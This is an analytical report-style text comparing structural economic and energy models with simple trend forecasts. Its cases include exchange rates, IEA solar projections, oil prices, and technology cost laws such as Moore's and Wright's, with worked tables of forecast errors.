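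Suppose half of any unusual growth in the fundamental carries over into the next quarter. If the fundamental grew by an extra 1% last quarter, the theory predicts that the exchange rate will rise this quarter by 0.33% with a discount factor b of 0.5, by 0.09% with b at 0.9 and by 0.01% with b at 0.99. Engel and West put the correlation between successive changes in the exchange rate at 0.27 when b is 0.5, which a standard test could detect with about 55 quarters of data. When b is 0.9, the correlation is 0.05, and detecting it would take 1,600 quarters, or 400 years. An economist with the correct theory and thirty years of data could therefore be unable to distinguish the exchange rate from a random walk.

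If exchange rates reflect expectations about fundamentals, they should help predict those fundamentals. Engel and West tested this on the dollar's rates against six other currencies from 1974 to 2001 and found some evidence for it, especially for variables such as money and prices. The evidence was modest and did not appear in every case, but it was much stronger than the evidence that fundamentals predict exchange rates. Rossi (2008), also commenting on the paper that Rogoff discussed, found that the relation had shifted over time, but that the evidence for it held up in tests that allow for such shifts.

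It is less certain how far the theorem applies to real currencies. Nason and Rogers (2008), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, extend it to a wider class of DSGE models. A 2021 paper with the same main title objects that a discount factor of exactly 1 has implausible consequences in a model of two whole economies, including perfect sharing of consumption risks between countries. Engel and West themselves note that unobserved shocks that follow a random walk could explain the same data.

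Engel and colleagues conclude that beating a random walk is too strong a requirement for accepting an exchange rate model. Rogoff accepts that the theorem may explain why fundamentals help so little in predicting exchange rates. But he points out that it cannot explain why the models lost the original test even with the true inputs, which included interest rates that already reflected expectations. He attributes that loss to unstable coefficients, a wrong specification or some other fault in the models. This objection seems right, and it means that losing with the true inputs damages a theory more than losing with forecast inputs.

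Even that kind of defeat does not prove a causal theory false. In the example with the moving equilibrium, the series closes half its gap every period, before and after the shift, as the theory holds. Only the equilibrium value of 10 is out of date. Predicting what would happen if a government moved the equilibrium again would still require the theory. But if its defenders can explain away every loss to a forecast with no theory, the theory needs to pass some other test, which Engel and West tried to provide for theirs.

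### Repairing a structural forecast

Economists have several ways to adapt structural forecasts after a shift without discarding the theory. The oldest is intercept correction, which adds the model's recent error to its next forecast. In the example, the old model starts from 15 and forecasts 12.5. Its last forecast was 5 too low, so the corrected forecast is 17.5, which is exactly right.

Differencing gets to the same forecast by another route. It subtracts last period's equation from this period's, so the equilibrium, which appears in both, cancels:

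forecast = last value + 0.5 × (last value − value before that)

Differencing the model keeps the theory's estimate of how fast the series adjusts but drops its estimate of where the series will settle. The differenced model misses by 5 in the period of the shift and by 0 afterwards. However, each forecast carries over the previous period's random shock, so when there is no shift its mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the original model and 1.33 for the no-change forecast.

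Averaging several recent errors reduces this cost but slows the recovery:

| Forecast | Errors in the first five periods after the shift | Mean squared error with shocks and no break |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| No-change | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 | 1.33 |
| Differenced model | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Old model plus the average of its last four errors | 5, 3.75, 2.5, 1.25, 0 | 1.25 |

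The first error is 5 in every row because none of these repairs can help a forecast made before the shift. The four-error average has a smaller total squared error than the differenced model when shifts of this size occur less than about once every 29 periods. It also does slightly better than the no-change forecast in quiet times, so the theory is useful here.

The 1996 paper by Clements and Hendry tested such corrections on British wages, retail prices and unemployment. They estimated a model on data up to the end of 1979 and made repeated forecasts for the years up to early 1993. The model contained a long-run relation between the three variables, which the recession of 1979–81 and the Thatcher government's policies may have altered. Its rival used only recent changes and had no long-run relation. Combining the average errors and the scatter that Clements and Hendry report for hourly earnings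 gives these typical errors, in approximate percentages:

| Forecast of earnings | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with long-run relation | 1.7 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| Same, plus its last error | 1.2 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Same, plus the average of its last four errors | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Model of changes only | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

Adding the last error and adding the four-error average both improved forecasts up to a year ahead. At three years, adding the last error made the forecasts less accurate. It cut their bias from 8.9% to 3.2% but more than tripled their scatter, because it repeated one quarter's random noise at every step. The four-error average avoided most of the added scatter, but the model of changes was still more accurate. All these forecasts come from one country after one upheaval, so the ranking might differ elsewhere.

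Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022) develop the averaging idea in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*. They show that a naive forecast amounts to estimating the long-run relation from only the latest data, so it adapts quickly but is noisy. Averaging several such estimates keeps much of the speed and removes some of the noise, especially at longer horizons. They tested this on British productivity and the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds, where existing forecasts had kept missing in the same direction. They report that smoothing can greatly reduce these errors. The productivity forecasts of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which the Economics Observatory uses to illustrate systematic error, looked five years ahead, so a forecaster who waits for each outcome before correcting the model will already have published several more forecasts with the same fault.

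## How did energy models compare with simple trends during the growth of solar power?

For well over a decade, successive International Energy Agency (IEA) projections of solar power were far too low. A constant-growth forecast made in 2010 would have been much more accurate over the next seven years. By 2018 the difference in accuracy was smaller, because solar power was growing more slowly in percentage terms and a constant-growth forecast could be far too high.

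The IEA publishes the projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. It produces them with a large structural model whose inputs include policy, costs, population and economic growth. The IEA called its central scenario New Policies from 2010 and renamed it Stated Policies in 2019. Solar capacity is measured in gigawatts (GW), and a large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW.

### The record

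The 2002 to 2010 editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 GW of solar capacity in 2015, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?*, an article from Greenpeace's journalism outlet, Unearthed. The world added about 50 GW. The 2010 edition projected a total of 180 GW for 2024, and pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports that the world reached this in January 2015. The 2011 edition projected that solar panels would generate 740 terawatt-hours in 2035 (pv magazine, *EuPD Research*, 2011). They generated more than 2,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 (pv magazine, *Solar generation grew by 30% in 2024, says IEA*, 2025).

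Later editions started from higher yearly additions but still projected that they would stop growing. In the 2015 edition, additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to calculations in Energy Watch Group's *IEA creates misleading future scenarios for solar power generation*. In the 2018 edition, they fell to 90 GW a year by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. In the 2019 edition, they stayed below 140 GW a year until 2040, according to Evans's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* (2019). The world added 593 GW in 2024, according to Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in pv magazine.

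Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that plots these editions together. Each projection starts from the latest actual additions and then stays roughly level, so the detailed model effectively produces a constant-increment forecast. Each year's edition corrects the starting level but not the slope. If additions actually grow by 30% a year, a level projection is too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year and 3.7 after five.

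The chart makes the projections look a little flatter than they were because it shows additions minus retirements, and Evans notes that the 2019 edition assumed 298 GW of retirements by 2040. The tables in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* imply that additions would rise slowly, from an average of 6 GW a year up to 2015 to 22 GW a year in the early 2030s.

### What simple trends would have given

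In the 2010 edition's central scenario, capacity reaches 57 GW in 2015, 110 GW in 2020 and 197 GW in 2025. Linear interpolation gives 78 GW for 2017 and 145 GW for 2022. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) gives a slightly higher projection for 2017, about 85 GW, against an actual total of 402 GW.

For the baselines, industry figures put world capacity at 1.43 GW at the end of 2000, 15.7 GW at the end of 2008 and 22.9 GW at the end of 2009. The latest increment was therefore 7.2 GW. The average growth rate over the nine years was

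(22.9 / 1.43)^(1/9) − 1 = 36.1% a year

and the constant-growth forecast for the end of 2017, eight years ahead, was

22.9 × 1.361^8 = 269 GW

A forecaster could also have used the growth rate of the last five years, 42.2%, or of the last year alone, 46.0%. The results, in gigawatts, are these:

| Forecast made in 2010 | End of 2017 (actual: 402) | Error | End of 2022 (actual: 1,185) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
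| IEA central scenario | 78 | 324 too low | 145 | 1,040 too low |
| No-change | 23 | 379 too low | 23 | 1,162 too low |
| Constant-increment | 81 | 321 too low | 117 | 1,068 too low |
| Constant-growth, 36.1% | 269 | 133 too low | 1,258 | 73 too high |
| Constant-growth, 42.2% | 382 | 20 too low | 2,218 | 1,033 too high |
| Constant-growth, 46.0% | 471 | 69 too high | 3,120 | 1,935 too high |

The scenario's error was 1.01 times that of the constant-increment forecast for 2017 and 0.97 times for 2022, so the model was about as accurate as repeating the last year's addition. For 2017, every version of the constant-growth forecast was much closer to the actual figure.

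For 2022, the result depends on how many years are used to calculate the growth rate. The nine-year rate gives an almost perfect forecast, which was partly luck. The five-year rate misses by as many gigawatts as the IEA scenario did, and the one-year rate misses by nearly twice as many. Proportional errors are a fairer measure for a quantity that grows fiftyfold, and by that measure even the one-year rate does better than the IEA scenario. Its forecast is too high by a factor of 2.6, while the scenario is too low by a factor of 8. But an electricity company that had built grid connections for the 3,120 GW given by the one-year rate would have built far too many.

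The 2018 edition gives a different result. The world had 402 GW at the end of 2017, after adding 98.9 GW that year. Even if additions had stayed at that level instead of declining, capacity in 2022 would have been

402 + 5 × 98.9 = 897 GW

which is 288 GW too low. The latest year's growth rate was 402 / 303 − 1, or 32.6%, and extending it gives 1,650 GW, which is 465 GW too high. With the average rate since 2009, 43%, the forecast is 2,411 GW, and the error is more than four times that of the flat projection. So on total capacity in 2022, flat additions beat constant growth.

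The order reverses for the additions themselves two years later. Additions had grown by 38.7% a year between 2009 and 2017, and extending that rate gives 979 GW for 2024, which is 386 GW too high and 1.7 times the outcome. A flat projection of 98.9 GW is 494 GW too low, or about a sixth of the outcome.

In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar energy's growth of 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013 and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, though they meant this only as an illustration of the trend. Solar generation grew by 30% in 2024, its fastest rate since 2017. Growth of no more than 30% a year from 2018 to 2024 leaves output at most 53% of what growth of 42.5% would have given, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 1.9 or more. That is a large error, but the IEA's scenarios from the same period were further off in the other direction.

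### Scenarios or forecasts?

In response to critics, an IEA spokesperson told DW that the *Outlook* contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". The central scenario is meant to show where announced policies lead, without guessing how governments might change them. If governments do more, the outcome will differ from the scenario even if the model is right. In a 2019 post that Evans quotes, Brent Wanner of the IEA argued that changes in Chinese policy had accelerated growth, and that renewables in the rest of the world were behind the comparable scenario from 2009.

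This defence of a conditional forecast is reasonable, and China's policies did matter a great deal, but policy seems unlikely to explain the whole error. The 2010 edition also included the 450 Scenario, which assumed much stronger policies designed to limit global warming. It put solar capacity at 138 GW in 2020 and 748 GW in 2035. Actual capacity passed the first figure before 2015 and the second by 2022. For policy to explain the whole error, governments must have supported solar power far more strongly than the 450 Scenario assumed. That is possible for solar alone, since the scenario also relied on nuclear power, wind and efficiency.

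The IEA's shorter-term reports are a better test because the IEA calls them forecasts, so its disclaimer about scenarios does not apply. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found the same pattern in them. The world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015, and the IEA's 2016 report forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Earlier reports had also predicted a fall followed by steady additions, but actual additions had risen every year for a decade. Unexpected policies may explain some of these errors.

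The IEA partly acknowledged the problem. In 2015 it began publishing an "accelerated case" beside its main forecast, and the 2016 version had 29% more new capacity than the main one. When asked about flat growth, the head of the IEA's renewables division said it was not the only possibility.

Many readers use the IEA's scenarios as forecasts, whatever the IEA calls them. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* notes that people were asking which scenario in the 2025 *World Energy Outlook* was the most likely future. The IEA's wording encourages this reading. Its *World Energy Outlook 2024* describes the central scenario as giving a sense of the energy sector's "direction of travel". A cleaner test of the 2010 model would be to rerun it with the policies that governments later adopted.

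### Why the projected additions stayed flat

Critics most often point to costs, because solar panels became cheaper much faster than the IEA assumed. The Energy Watch Group, a network of scientists and parliamentarians, complained in 2015 that the costs the IEA had assumed for 2025–2040 had already been reached, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). An article in the trade magazine PES put the IEA's figures for 2012 at two to three times market prices. In 2016 Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst, expected the cost of complete solar systems to fall by 5–10% a year, while the IEA assumed 4%.

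Financing costs also matter, because almost all the expense of a solar farm comes at the start. Evans reports that in 2019 the IEA assumed a cost of capital of 7–8% for every way of generating electricity. For offshore wind in Europe, using the actual rate of about 4% cut the estimated cost of electricity from around $140 to $100 per megawatt-hour. A similar correction would have made solar power more competitive in the model.

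Koomey thinks the model treated policy as the main driver of growth, or perhaps the only one. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies when they expired almost doubled yearly installations by 2040. But solar costs had fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world starts with 402 GW and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, capacity grows sixfold, or by about 2.6 doublings, and costs fall by roughly half. It is hard to see why yearly demand for panels would not rise as a result. Koomey also asks why additions would stop growing under the same policies that had been producing rapid growth.

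Another possible cause is a growth cap, a limit that modellers set on how fast a technology can spread or how large a share it can take. Koomey only suggests this for the IEA's model, but around 1999 Koomey and colleagues found that three layers of such limits held back wind power in an American government model, even under high carbon taxes. Henze (2023), a master's thesis on the integrated assessment models that climate researchers use, lists related faults: cautious assumptions about learning, poorly justified minimum costs, and cost penalties on fast-growing industries.

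Some reasons for expecting a slowdown are sound. Solar panels all produce the most around midday, so each new panel lowers the price paid for the others' electricity. The IEA calls this a decline in system value and includes it in its analysis, but the effect seems to have set in much too early in the model.

Several critics blame politics for the IEA's errors. Hans-Josef Fell of the Energy Watch Group told DW that the agency reflects its member governments' commitment to fossil fuels. There is little evidence of deliberate bias, and solar power's own supporters made similar errors. *Solar Generation* (2008), by Greenpeace and the European solar industry association EPIA, compares the market with their earlier forecasts. In 2001 they had predicted installations of 1.34 GW in 2007, but the actual figure was 2.39 GW. Their forecast for 2010 was 2.81 GW, which the world had far exceeded by 2009.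 These forecasts were too low even though they assumed growth of about 27% a year.

The model was much better at projecting total energy demand than solar power. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report that a study of all editions from 1993 to 2022 found its demand projections largely accurate and its solar projections too low throughout. Breyer is a long-standing critic of the IEA, which makes the favourable finding about demand more persuasive. Total demand changes by a few per cent a year, so a model can leave out a powerful growth process and still get demand nearly right.

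### Has solar growth finally slowed?

The IEA has raised its solar projections a great deal. The 2019 edition raised projected solar output in 2040 by 23% from the previous year's edition. The 2024 edition projected that solar generation would quadruple by 2030, according to *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). That is growth of about 22% a year from 2023, much closer to a constant-growth forecast than anything in the 2010 edition.

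Some IEA projections still show roughly flat annual additions, however. In the 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario, which assumes no new policies, the world adds about 540 GW a year up to 2035, similar to the 2024 level (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). The LUT figure for 2024 is 593 GW, probably because capacity was rated differently. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity for 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Over six calendar years, that averages 600 GW a year.

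*"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) reports on a new book that examines the IEA's record of underestimating solar growth. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect annual solar additions to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030 and say they may reach 3,000 GW during the 2030s.

The IEA has repeatedly predicted a slowdown, but this time there is other evidence of one. Solar additions grew by an average of 29% a year between 2017 and 2024, down from 39% over the previous eight years. At 29%, they would have reached about 770 GW in 2025 and 990 GW in 2026. But Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports that total renewable additions are falling in 2026. Solar power makes up at least three quarters of that total, so if solar additions had grown by 29%, the total would have risen unless wind and hydropower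 additions had almost stopped. Solar additions in 2026 have therefore fallen below their earlier growth trend.

The case is weaker for 2025. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, a summary of its 2025 report, forecast 4,600 GW of new renewable capacity by 2030, about 80% of it solar. That averages 610 to 740 GW of solar a year, depending on whether the period counts as six years or five, so the IEA did not expect growth of 29% to continue. It had lowered its forecast slightly because the United States was ending tax incentives early and China had replaced fixed prices with auctions. Both policy changes could be temporary, and a single year's dip does not show that solar has reached its final, slower phase.

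### American projections and the price of oil

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, regularly publishes comparisons of its past projections with the outcomes. They show errors of a few per cent for total American energy use, but tens of per cent for oil and gas prices. Like the IEA, the EIA stresses that its main projections assume existing laws stay unchanged.

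An error of a few per cent needs to be compared with a baseline. If a country's energy use rises by 2% over ten years and a model projected a rise of 6%, the projection is about 4% too high, while a no-change forecast would have been about 2% too low. Small errors for slow-moving quantities are therefore weak evidence that a model correctly represents what drives them.

For solar power, the EIA's projections had much the same fault as the IEA's. The EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2016* (2016) projected that solar capacity in the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would stay at 93 GW from 2020 to 2030. Across the whole OECD, it projected that additions would fall from an average of 10 GW a year before 2020 to 2.4 GW a year in the five years after. It also projected that the OECD and non-OECD Asia together would reach 273 GW in 2020. The world already had about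 303 GW at the end of 2016, most of it in those regions.

Oil prices, by contrast, have no steady growth to extrapolate, and the no-change forecast performs well. In *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, Alquist and Kilian (2010) found that it generally had smaller errors than forecasts based on futures prices at horizons of up to a year. One might expect futures prices to contain the market's best guess, since buyers and sellers agree on them today for delivery at a later date.

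Storage partly explains the result. Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel and storing it for a year, including interest, costs $6. The one-year futures price cannot stay much above $86, because traders would buy oil now, store it and sell it forward at a profit. The futures price can fall further below today's price when oil is scarce, but it often stays fairly close, so it adds little to the no-change forecast. Futures prices can also include a premium for bearing risk, which biases them as forecasts of the later price.

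Baumeister and Kilian (2012), in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, forecast oil prices using the data on oil production, inventories and world economic activity that were available at the time. Their forecasts beat the no-change forecast at horizons of a few months, but the advantage shrank as the horizon lengthened. Energy models that project decades ahead need oil and gas prices as inputs, but short-term forecasts like these are of little use to them.

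None of these methods protects much against a sudden fall in prices. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 and less than $50 in January 2015. A no-change forecast made that summer was too high by a factor of two within seven months, and futures prices had given hardly any warning.

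## How well do trend forecasts of technology costs and adoption perform?

Forecasts that extend a technology's past rate of cost decline have usually been more accurate than those from experts or energy models, although they are often wrong by a factor of two after ten years. Forecasts of how widely a technology will eventually spread are much less reliable, because it is almost impossible to tell from early growth the level at which growth will stop.

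### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters have since turned Moore's law into a general rule that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage g each year:

cost after t years = cost now × (1 − g)^t

This is the constant-growth forecast applied to a falling cost. Wright's law links cost to production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

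future cost = cost now × (future cumulative output / cumulative output now)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80, a fall of 20%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimate that w is 0.38 for solar panels, a fall of 23% per doubling, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things. If that is right, forecasters can use Wright's law, but not Moore's law, to estimate how much cheaper solar panels would become if governments bought more of them. But to forecast the cost in a particular year with Wright's law, they must also forecast output.

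Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart when output grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 10.6% a year, and Moore's law with a 10.6% annual decline fits the data equally well. The forecasts differ only if output growth changes. If cumulative output began to double every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% annual fall in cost, while Moore's law would still predict 10.6%.

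Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979, and the solar data match it closely. Multiplying w by the growth rate of cumulative output gives an annual fall of 0.1209 in the logarithm of cost, compared with a measured average of 0.1213.

Cumulative output smooths out the ups and downs in production that could otherwise help tell the laws apart. In Lafond and colleagues' data for methanol, the standard deviation of growth was about 8 percentage points for yearly output but only 0.4 for cumulative output. Causation can also run from price to output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

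The Second World War provides a better test, because armies did not order more weapons simply in response to lower prices. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studied this period. According to RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law Part 1*, the paper found that growth in cumulative production explained about half of the fall in cost, and unspecified factors that changed over time explained the rest. Both laws therefore seem to be partly right.

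### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and a large number of chemicals. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. When changes are small, both can be read as approximate proportions, so 0.05 means about 5%. Shocks have lasting effects in this model, so each forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found this more accurate on average than extending a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons.

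For each forecast, they took six consecutive years of costs, averaged the five yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. Estimated volatility, K, ranged from 0.02 for milk to 0.83 for DNA sequencing, so they divided each error by the technology's K before combining the results. Technologies that improved faster also tended to be more volatile.

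### How the errors grow

The expected size of the errors follows from the model. Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and wants the log cost τ years ahead. The forecast adds τ times the estimated trend to the latest value. The outcome adds τ times the true trend, plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = τ × (true trend − estimated trend) + sum of the next τ shocks

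Each shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum has variance K²τ. The estimated trend is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake in the trend by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For K = 0.15 and τ = m = 10, the variance is 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45. The standard deviation is 0.67, and e^0.67 is about 1.96, so a typical error is a factor of about two. Roughly a third of outcomes would be less than half the forecast or more than double it.

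Half of that variance comes from future shocks and half from not knowing the true trend. Over longer horizons the trend matters more, so additional history becomes more valuable. These are the typical error factors for K = 0.15:

| Years ahead | With 10 yearly changes | With 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 3.20 | 2.34 |

The right-hand column corresponds to the solar panel data that Farmer and Lafond had in 2013. They forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year and estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

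In the hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. Adjusting for it raises the typical ten-year error in the example from a factor of 1.96 to about 2.4. However, they chose the size of the adjustment to match the errors, and the average autocorrelation they measured in the individual series was much weaker than the adjustment implies. Some of the extra error may therefore have other causes, such as changes in the underlying trends.

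Farmer and Lafond found that using more history made the forecasts more accurate, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly. This would be surprising if rates of improvement often changed. More than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

A no-change forecast avoids errors in estimating the trend but misses the trend itself, so its mean squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². By the same algebra, extending the trend has the smaller expected squared error at any horizon if the true yearly change μ is larger in size than K/√m. With K = 0.15 and ten yearly changes, this threshold is 4.7% a year. A technology whose cost falls by 10% a year is well above it, and at ten years the root-mean-square error from extending its trend is 0.61 times that of the no-change forecast.

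Primary aluminium does not pass. Its cost fell by about 2% a year with a K of 0.08, and a trend estimated from five yearly changes would have to be at least 3.6% a year to pass. The no-change forecast can still be better for technologies that improve slowly.

### Rival cost laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six cost laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The first four were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual output because large factories make each unit more cheaply. The fifth combined Wright's law with Goddard's, and the sixth combined Wright's law with Moore's.

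Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly worse. Goddard's law did badly at short horizons, and the combination of Goddard's and Wright's laws did badly at long ones. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of time and cumulative output when the two rise together. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster gains more by knowing how predictable a technology is than by choosing the best law.

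Lafond and colleagues later repeated the comparison of Moore's and Wright's laws, using random walk models and data on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true future values of cumulative output, just as Meese and Rogoff had supplied true future inputs in their exchange rate test. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too. In practice, future output must also be forecast, and errors in that forecast could easily cancel such a small advantage.

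A fairer test of Wright's law would need many cases in which output growth changed sharply, but Nagy and colleagues had almost none. They suggested that over long periods Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's, partly because information technologies have improved faster than exponentially.

Wright's law also does not specify whose experience counts. Suppose a country has built 1 GW of a technology, out of a world total of 20 GW, and then builds another 1 GW. If only local experience counts, cumulative output has doubled, and a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by 20%. If experience anywhere in the world counts, cumulative output has risen by 5% and the cost falls by only 1.6%. *The structure of technological learning* finds that such choices materially change cost projections for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, even with the same assumed learning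 rate.

The learning rate may also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching cargo into space has followed Wright's law almost perfectly, but that a statistical test suggests faster progress per doubling since 2010.

### Experts and energy models

Experts might notice an invention or a change in policy before it affects costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and Díaz Anadón, 2021) tested whether this helps them forecast energy costs. It compared actual costs in 2019 with the ranges experts had given in earlier surveys, and with forecasts that versions of Moore's and Wright's laws produced from the data available at various past dates. All the forecasts were for at most ten years ahead.

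Statistical forecasts had more accurate medians than expert forecasts for five of the six technologies compared in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The statistical ranges, meant to cover 90% of the possibilities, also contained the actual cost much more often. The experts' main fault seems to have been overconfidence, and they again generally gave narrower ranges in separate forecasts for 2030.

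Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think policies and market changes across the whole energy sector were the likely cause. If so, the six results partly reflect the same changes, and the comparison is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that statistical methods beat experts in most cases.

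After wind power prices fell faster than forecast, experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015 (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*).

Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for predicting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The method could help forecast costs for new technologies that have no cost history to extend.

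The contrast with energy models is larger. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams that run integrated assessment models. The projected cost fell by 2.6% a year on average, and by less than 6% a year in every projection. The actual cost fell by 15% a year.

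Over ten years, these rates leave very different costs:

| Annual fall | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% | 3.9 times |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 10% (rough long-run trend) | 35% | 1.8 times |
| 15% (actual) | 20% | none |

Extending the long-run trend would also have overestimated the cost, but by much less than any of the models. Many of the models contain Wright's law, but modellers add minimum costs and growth caps, partly to stop the calculation from switching to solar power implausibly quickly. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. As with the IEA's projections of solar additions, caution about a fast-growing technology led to errors in one direction.

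Way and colleagues acknowledge that modellers call these results projections and do not intend them as forecasts. The paper's own hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries were reasonably accurate, with most outcomes inside the 95% ranges. But these hindcasts applied Wright's law to the amount of each technology that was later installed, while the energy models had to project that amount and got it badly wrong, so the comparison favours Wright's law. A better comparison uses a forecast of 2020 solar costs that was published in 2010 and based on Wright's law. According to Way and colleagues, it was far more accurate than any IEA or integrated assessment projection from the time. They also note that the energy models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

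### The missing failures

Nearly all this evidence comes from technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies for not improving, but they judged improvement over each full series, including the years they were going to forecast, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose cost in their data rose by about 13% a year. They got similar results when they repeated the test on random halves of the remaining technologies, but this check can't reveal a bias that affects the whole collection.

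Lafond and colleagues say their data probably have a strong sample bias, because the series come from earlier publications about experience curves. Researchers are more likely to publish one for a product that got cheaper. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

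This matters most for new technologies. If a technology has no true trend and a K of 0.10, the average of five yearly changes has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, so about one such technology in six will appear to be getting cheaper by at least 4.5% a year on average. Anyone who picks the most promising of many new technologies and extends its trend will often be disappointed. The hindcasts are better evidence about technologies such as solar panels, which have improved for decades.

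### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Costs can keep falling for a very long time, but adoption has to stop somewhere. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls as the quantity y approaches its ceiling L:

growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

While adoption y is far below the ceiling L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. If growth starts at 40% a year, it is still 35% when adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and 18% at the halfway point. Ordinary fluctuations can easily hide a fall from 40% to 35%.

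The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow by 40% a year:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 3.83 | 3.84 |
| 6 | 7.07 | 7.48 | 7.53 |
| 12 | 36 | 54 | 57 |
| 20 | 89 | 456 | 837 |

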